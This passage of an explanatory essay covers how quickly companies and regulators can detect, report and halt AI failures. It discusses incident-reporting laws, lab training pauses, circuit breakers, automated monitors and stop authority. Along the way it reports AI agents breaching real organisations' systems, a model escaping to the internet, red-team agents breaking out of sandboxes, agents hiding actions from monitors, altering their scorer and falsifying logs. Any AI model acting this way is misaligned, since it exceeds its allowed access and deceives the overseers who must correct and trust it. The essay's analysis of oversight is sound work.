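All six cases here are ones that someone recognized, because no one can date a divergence that hasn't been found. The Medicare breach nearly went undetected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister's concern that the government's own systems had missed it, and Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had led the company to search its old records.

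That search has since led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, so one conspicuous failure led to the discovery of many less conspicuous ones. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 specialised processors to go through some 50 million gigabytes of data. A company that spent less would probably find fewer incidents and might look safer. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. That may be correct, but it is weak evidence that none occurred unless we know how thoroughly Anthropic looked.

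Even when a company finds an incident, the public may not hear of it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious ones to regulators. Known cases therefore come disproportionately from companies that look for incidents and publish what they find, and from systems whose victims can draw public attention to the harm.

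Recent divergences also seem to be corrected faster than they really are, because the slowest corrections haven't happened yet. Suppose 100 divergences start on the same day, and people correct 50 after one month and the other 50 after ten years. A list of corrected cases made after five years would include only the first 50, all of which took one month. The average for all 100 is just over five years. ChatGPT has existed for only about four years, so no failure in it could yet have lasted as long as Robodebt.

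Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, toward slow corrections. Software companies often withdraw a faulty update within hours, without a public inquiry. Robodebt and Horizon are famous because they went on for so long. The six cases therefore cannot show how long a typical correction takes, or what share of divergences people correct.

Two independent searches could give a rough idea of how many incidents have been missed. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in its records and outside auditors find 30, 20 of which the company also found. The company has found two thirds of the auditors' incidents. If it has also found two thirds of all incidents, there were 60 in total, 10 of which neither search found. The true number would be higher if some incidents were hard for anyone to find, for example because the system had learned to hide them.

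## How fast would institutions have to be, and can they be?

The telephone company had nine months to respond and needed eight. An institution has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act within the time available, so a month wasted at one stage leaves a month less for the others.

In the earlier example of six doublings, the window is 24 months if the divergence doubles every four months and six months if it doubles every month. The budget below is only one way to divide each window. It reserves a sixth of the time because the first repair may fail and the growth rate is hard to estimate.

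| Stage | 6-month window | 24-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 months | 8 months |
| Deciding | 1 month | 4 months |
| Acting | 2 months | 8 months |
| Reserve | 1 month | 4 months |

Some recent responses would fit even the shorter budget. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in five days. But the company took almost eight weeks to understand why its agents' message board mattered, nearly all the time a six-month window would allow for noticing a problem. Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach after 83 days, too late for the shorter budget but well within the longer one. Robodebt ran for over four years, too long for either budget.

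New laws take much longer than emergency stops. Legislators introduced New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, in March 2025 and the governor signed it that December, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. She signed amendments in March 2026 that delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. That is about 22 months from introduction to enforcement, whereas the longer budget allows 12 months for both deciding and acting. A government that starts writing a law only after it finds a divergence will therefore probably be too late in either window, so it needs to already have the power to act when it finds one.

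### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets welfare benefits, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 73* of the Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers are allowed to submit an incomplete report first.

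In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The duty to report under Article 73 still formally applies from August 2026, but the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably covers few systems, if any, before December 2027.

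The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. A divergence that doubled every month could nearly double between updates.

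The duties began on 2 August 2025. But the EU's AI Office could not enforce them for new models until a year later, and it has to wait until August 2027 for models already on the market (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's amended text (New York State Senate) gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed 15 days, as in California, and wanted companies to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators insisted on 72 hours and on including cases where a company reasonably believes an incident has happened.

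| Rules | Status in autumn 2026 | Usual deadline | Shortest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Main rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days | 2 days |
| EU code, general-purpose models | In use, voluntary | 15 days (5 for a serious cyber breach) | 2 days |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |

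All of these deadlines would fit within a six-month window, and some companies already work to much shorter ones. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had one hour to report serious cyber incidents (Kunert, 2025). Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* lists a 24-hour limit for manufacturers to give a first warning of a severe security incident in a product.

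### What the deadlines leave out

These limits start when a company becomes aware of an incident, while response time starts when someone could have detected it. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A five-day limit like the one in the EU code would have cut the total delay from 83 days to 59, but it would not have shortened the first 54.

Such a rule can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for each later one, but a developer that never searches its records may learn nothing it has to report. New York reduces this problem by starting the reporting period when a company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, though the company still has to learn those facts.

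The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. In New York, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify. A complaints desk that slowly stopped solving complaints would not qualify either, however large the gap between its metric and its actual performance became.

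The EU's definition is broader because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) counts harm that a malfunction causes indirectly. The definition could therefore cover an AI version of Robodebt once the high-risk rules apply. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the draft is dated 23 September.

Other people also need to hear about an incident to check their own systems. California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals once a year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. If a Californian company reports an incident the day after the state publishes its totals, the public may wait a year for the next ones, twice as long as the shorter window.

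Both states will also accept reports from the public. Officials must review reports from developers and may review the others. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* serves companies that build products on someone else's model, so it would not help a customer trying to get a telephone repaired.

### From a report to an order

Under Article 73, a national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing a product from the market. A company that used its full 15 days to report could face such measures 22 days after becoming aware of an incident. On paper, that leaves over five months of the shorter window for everything else. But no binding EU order under these rules was publicly known by October 2026, so nobody can say how long one takes in practice. An authority might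 spend the seven days asking for documents, and a company might challenge an order in court. The reporting provisions in California and New York set no deadline for officials to act.

Liu proposes a stricter measure of official delay. He writes about robots, but his indicators would suit other AI systems. The clock starts when someone verifies a signal and stops only at a substantive response, such as a change in an enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review or the delivery of funded support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By this measure, the March 2017 tribunal ruling against Robodebt would not have stopped the clock either, because the department changed nothing in response.

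He would also record how often companies report, how long each report takes and what share of systems the reports cover. Low coverage can hide slow repairs. Suppose an authority hears about 20 of every 100 faulty systems and has each repaired in 30 days, while the other 80 take two years. The authority's records show a 30-day response, but the average over all 100 is 590 days.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that authority over a system is real only if people have enough time to understand a problem, challenge a decision and still change the outcome. It suggests that each AI developer publish how long it took to build a new generation of its system and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking falls behind, unresolved findings carry over into the next generation, creating a backlog the paper calls review debt.

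Suppose a company builds a new generation every four months and its one review team needs six months to check each of them. The results for the first generation arrive six months after it is ready. The second waits two months for the team, so its results take eight months. The delay grows by two months each time and reaches 24 months by the tenth generation, the length of the longer window. A second review team would remove the backlog, but outsiders would not know the company needed one without the two figures.

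Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to state in advance what a review must complete before the next step begins, though a review that finishes on time can still be wrong. They don't claim that checking has to be as fast as building. They expect developers to manipulate the measured times for both, for example by starting the building clock late, so they would have an outside supervisor keep the raw records.

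### How fast the laboratories stopped

AI companies can act faster than governments because they already control the systems. In July 2026, OpenAI blocked the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in one day after its monitoring raised an alert. According to an August post by OpenAI, it also paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and announced this pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

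On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors detecting them.

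Three weeks after training resumed, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Eleven days was enough time to make repairs, but it is less clear whether it was enough to confirm that they worked.

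One of the flaws OpenAI found, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, also shows that a repair can exist without reaching users. Brotli's developers corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but did not release a new version at the time. Other software went on using the faulty version for months.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

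These examples show that AI companies can stop within a day or so of recognising an emergency, even at considerable expense. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But each stop came after a break-in or an escape, and the longest known ones lasted weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The original pledge would have required Anthropic to stop before any harm occurred, and to stay stopped until the safeguards were ready. The summer's stops are weak evidence that any company would voluntarily pause in this way.

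OpenAI's two training pauses also gained little time. They lasted 25 days in total, about 14% of a six-month window and 3% of a 24-month one. They did nothing to slow divergence in systems customers were already using.

### Stops agreed in advance

People can save time by agreeing on a response in advance. In the budget above, the time for noticing runs out with four of the six doublings still to come, when the divergence is a sixteenth of the size at which it becomes uncorrectable. If it becomes uncorrectable at 64 points, people have to start deciding at four points. If they have already agreed on a response, they can skip the deciding stage and wait until eight points, when the evidence will be clearer.

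Stock exchanges have used automatic stops of this kind, known as circuit breakers, since the crash of October 1987. In the United States, trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day. The halts give traders time to find out what is happening, and nobody has to argue for one during a panic.

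In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, stock prices fell to the 7% limit on four days but never reached the 13% limit. The halts may have calmed the market, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Prices reached both limits that day. They did so again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. It likely failed partly because traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it, which pushes prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. The limits were also only two percentage points apart, so a small further fall after the first halt was enough to close the market.

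An AI company that expected a compulsory pause might similarly rush to finish a training run, or classify an incident as minor to stay below the limit. A share index is also much easier to monitor than a divergence, because everyone can see the price. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the principle of circuit breakers but not their thresholds, and point out that even with a fixed rule, people must still define, measure and verify the trigger.

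### Monitors that work at machine speed

An automated monitor can read every action an AI agent takes, which no human team could do. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Monitors mainly shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, which was the longest part of OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach.

But people still have to check the alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Managers could set the monitor to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more of the harmful actions.

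A monitor's count of alarms is also a metric, so it can diverge from what it is meant to measure. If developers train agents on the monitor's verdicts, the agents may learn to avoid triggering alarms, as the systems in Christiano's story learned to pass audits. Agents can also interfere with the evidence directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July, OpenAI's agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A separate system should therefore keep the logs, and people should sometimes check samples that raised no alarm. These measures slow monitoring a little, but a fast monitor that agents have learned to evade is worse than none if people rely on it.

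### People with the authority to stop

Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and nobody may punish them for doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to give staff who object the same protection. They would also put an independent supervisor inside each company with the power to stop large training runs, releases, or agents working outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and a fund shared by all the companies would pay for the supervisor.

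Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that an evaluator can only ask questions, warn and publish. They found no AI company that had named an outsider with the power to stop anything.

People who have the authority to intervene do not always use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation behind the later break-in could continue. They were wrong, but the decision may have seemed reasonable given what they knew. A supervisor who saw the same alert without understanding the message board might well have agreed.

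Practice would help with this. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and would have companies test it in front of independent observers. They also warn against judging a supervisor by the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean either vigilance or poor work earlier on. They think the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is more informative.

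### Slowing the process itself

Slowing a divergence usually gains more time than detecting it earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve frontier AI more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details still needed work.

The main objection is that no company can slow the others. If four of five companies halve their pace, the people affected by the fifth company's systems have no more time than before, and the fifth may win customers from the other four. Amodei accepts part of this argument. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he says that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

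Spending commitments also make a slowdown harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, many of them lasting years. A company that has promised to pay for that much capacity loses a great deal of money by leaving it idle. Still, rivals have sometimes accepted limits that each could check, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

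Other critics in the industry think companies should concentrate on better engineering and let independent evaluators check it, much as auditors check accounts. This would be the better course if engineers can make systems safe as quickly as they make them more capable. OpenAI's September tests give this view some support, because the agents' escapes led to repairs within days. But the tests were designed to find ways out of a closed environment, which are fairly easy to recognise. A slower pace would be more useful against divergences that take months to appear.

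Slower development of new models would not necessarily slow a divergence in a system already in use. The telephone company could keep the same AI model for years, and its gap would still grow as the model learned more ways to close complaints. To slow that growth, managers would have to limit how often the model learned from its closing rate or how many customers it dealt with.

### The price of acting early

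All of these methods produce false alarms if people use them early enough. Suppose a stop costs $50 million and a missed divergence costs $5 billion. Stopping is worth it whenever the chance of a real divergence is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 stops in 100 would be unnecessary, and the people who ordered them would find it hard to keep their authority. If a stop cost only $5 million, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Cheaper stops let people act on weaker evidence, but they also lead to more false alarms, which people must be willing to accept as routine.

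act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that this may not always hold in practice. If companies come to expect punishment for reporting early, they will wait until they are certain.

Laws are harder to reverse than a two-week pause, so mistakes in them last longer. Liu refers to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, but may be too entrenched to change once they are clear. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. By 2025, according to the European Commission, consultations had revealed enough problems with putting it into practice that the law needed amending. New York rewrote its own law before it took effect. Both governments corrected their rules, but the EU's correction delayed the main high-risk protections for the listed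 uses by at least 16 months.

Officials can limit the damage from a hasty rule by setting it to expire unless someone renews it. This works best for small, reversible measures. At the telephone company, a rule that human staff must call back 200 customers a month would have cost little, and managers could have dropped it after a year if the calls turned up no problems. In month 3, when the two figures were 19 points apart, the calls would probably have revealed the gap at once. A law banning AI complaints desks would also have stopped the gap from growing, but it would have closed the good desks too, and legislators might have taken years to repeal it.
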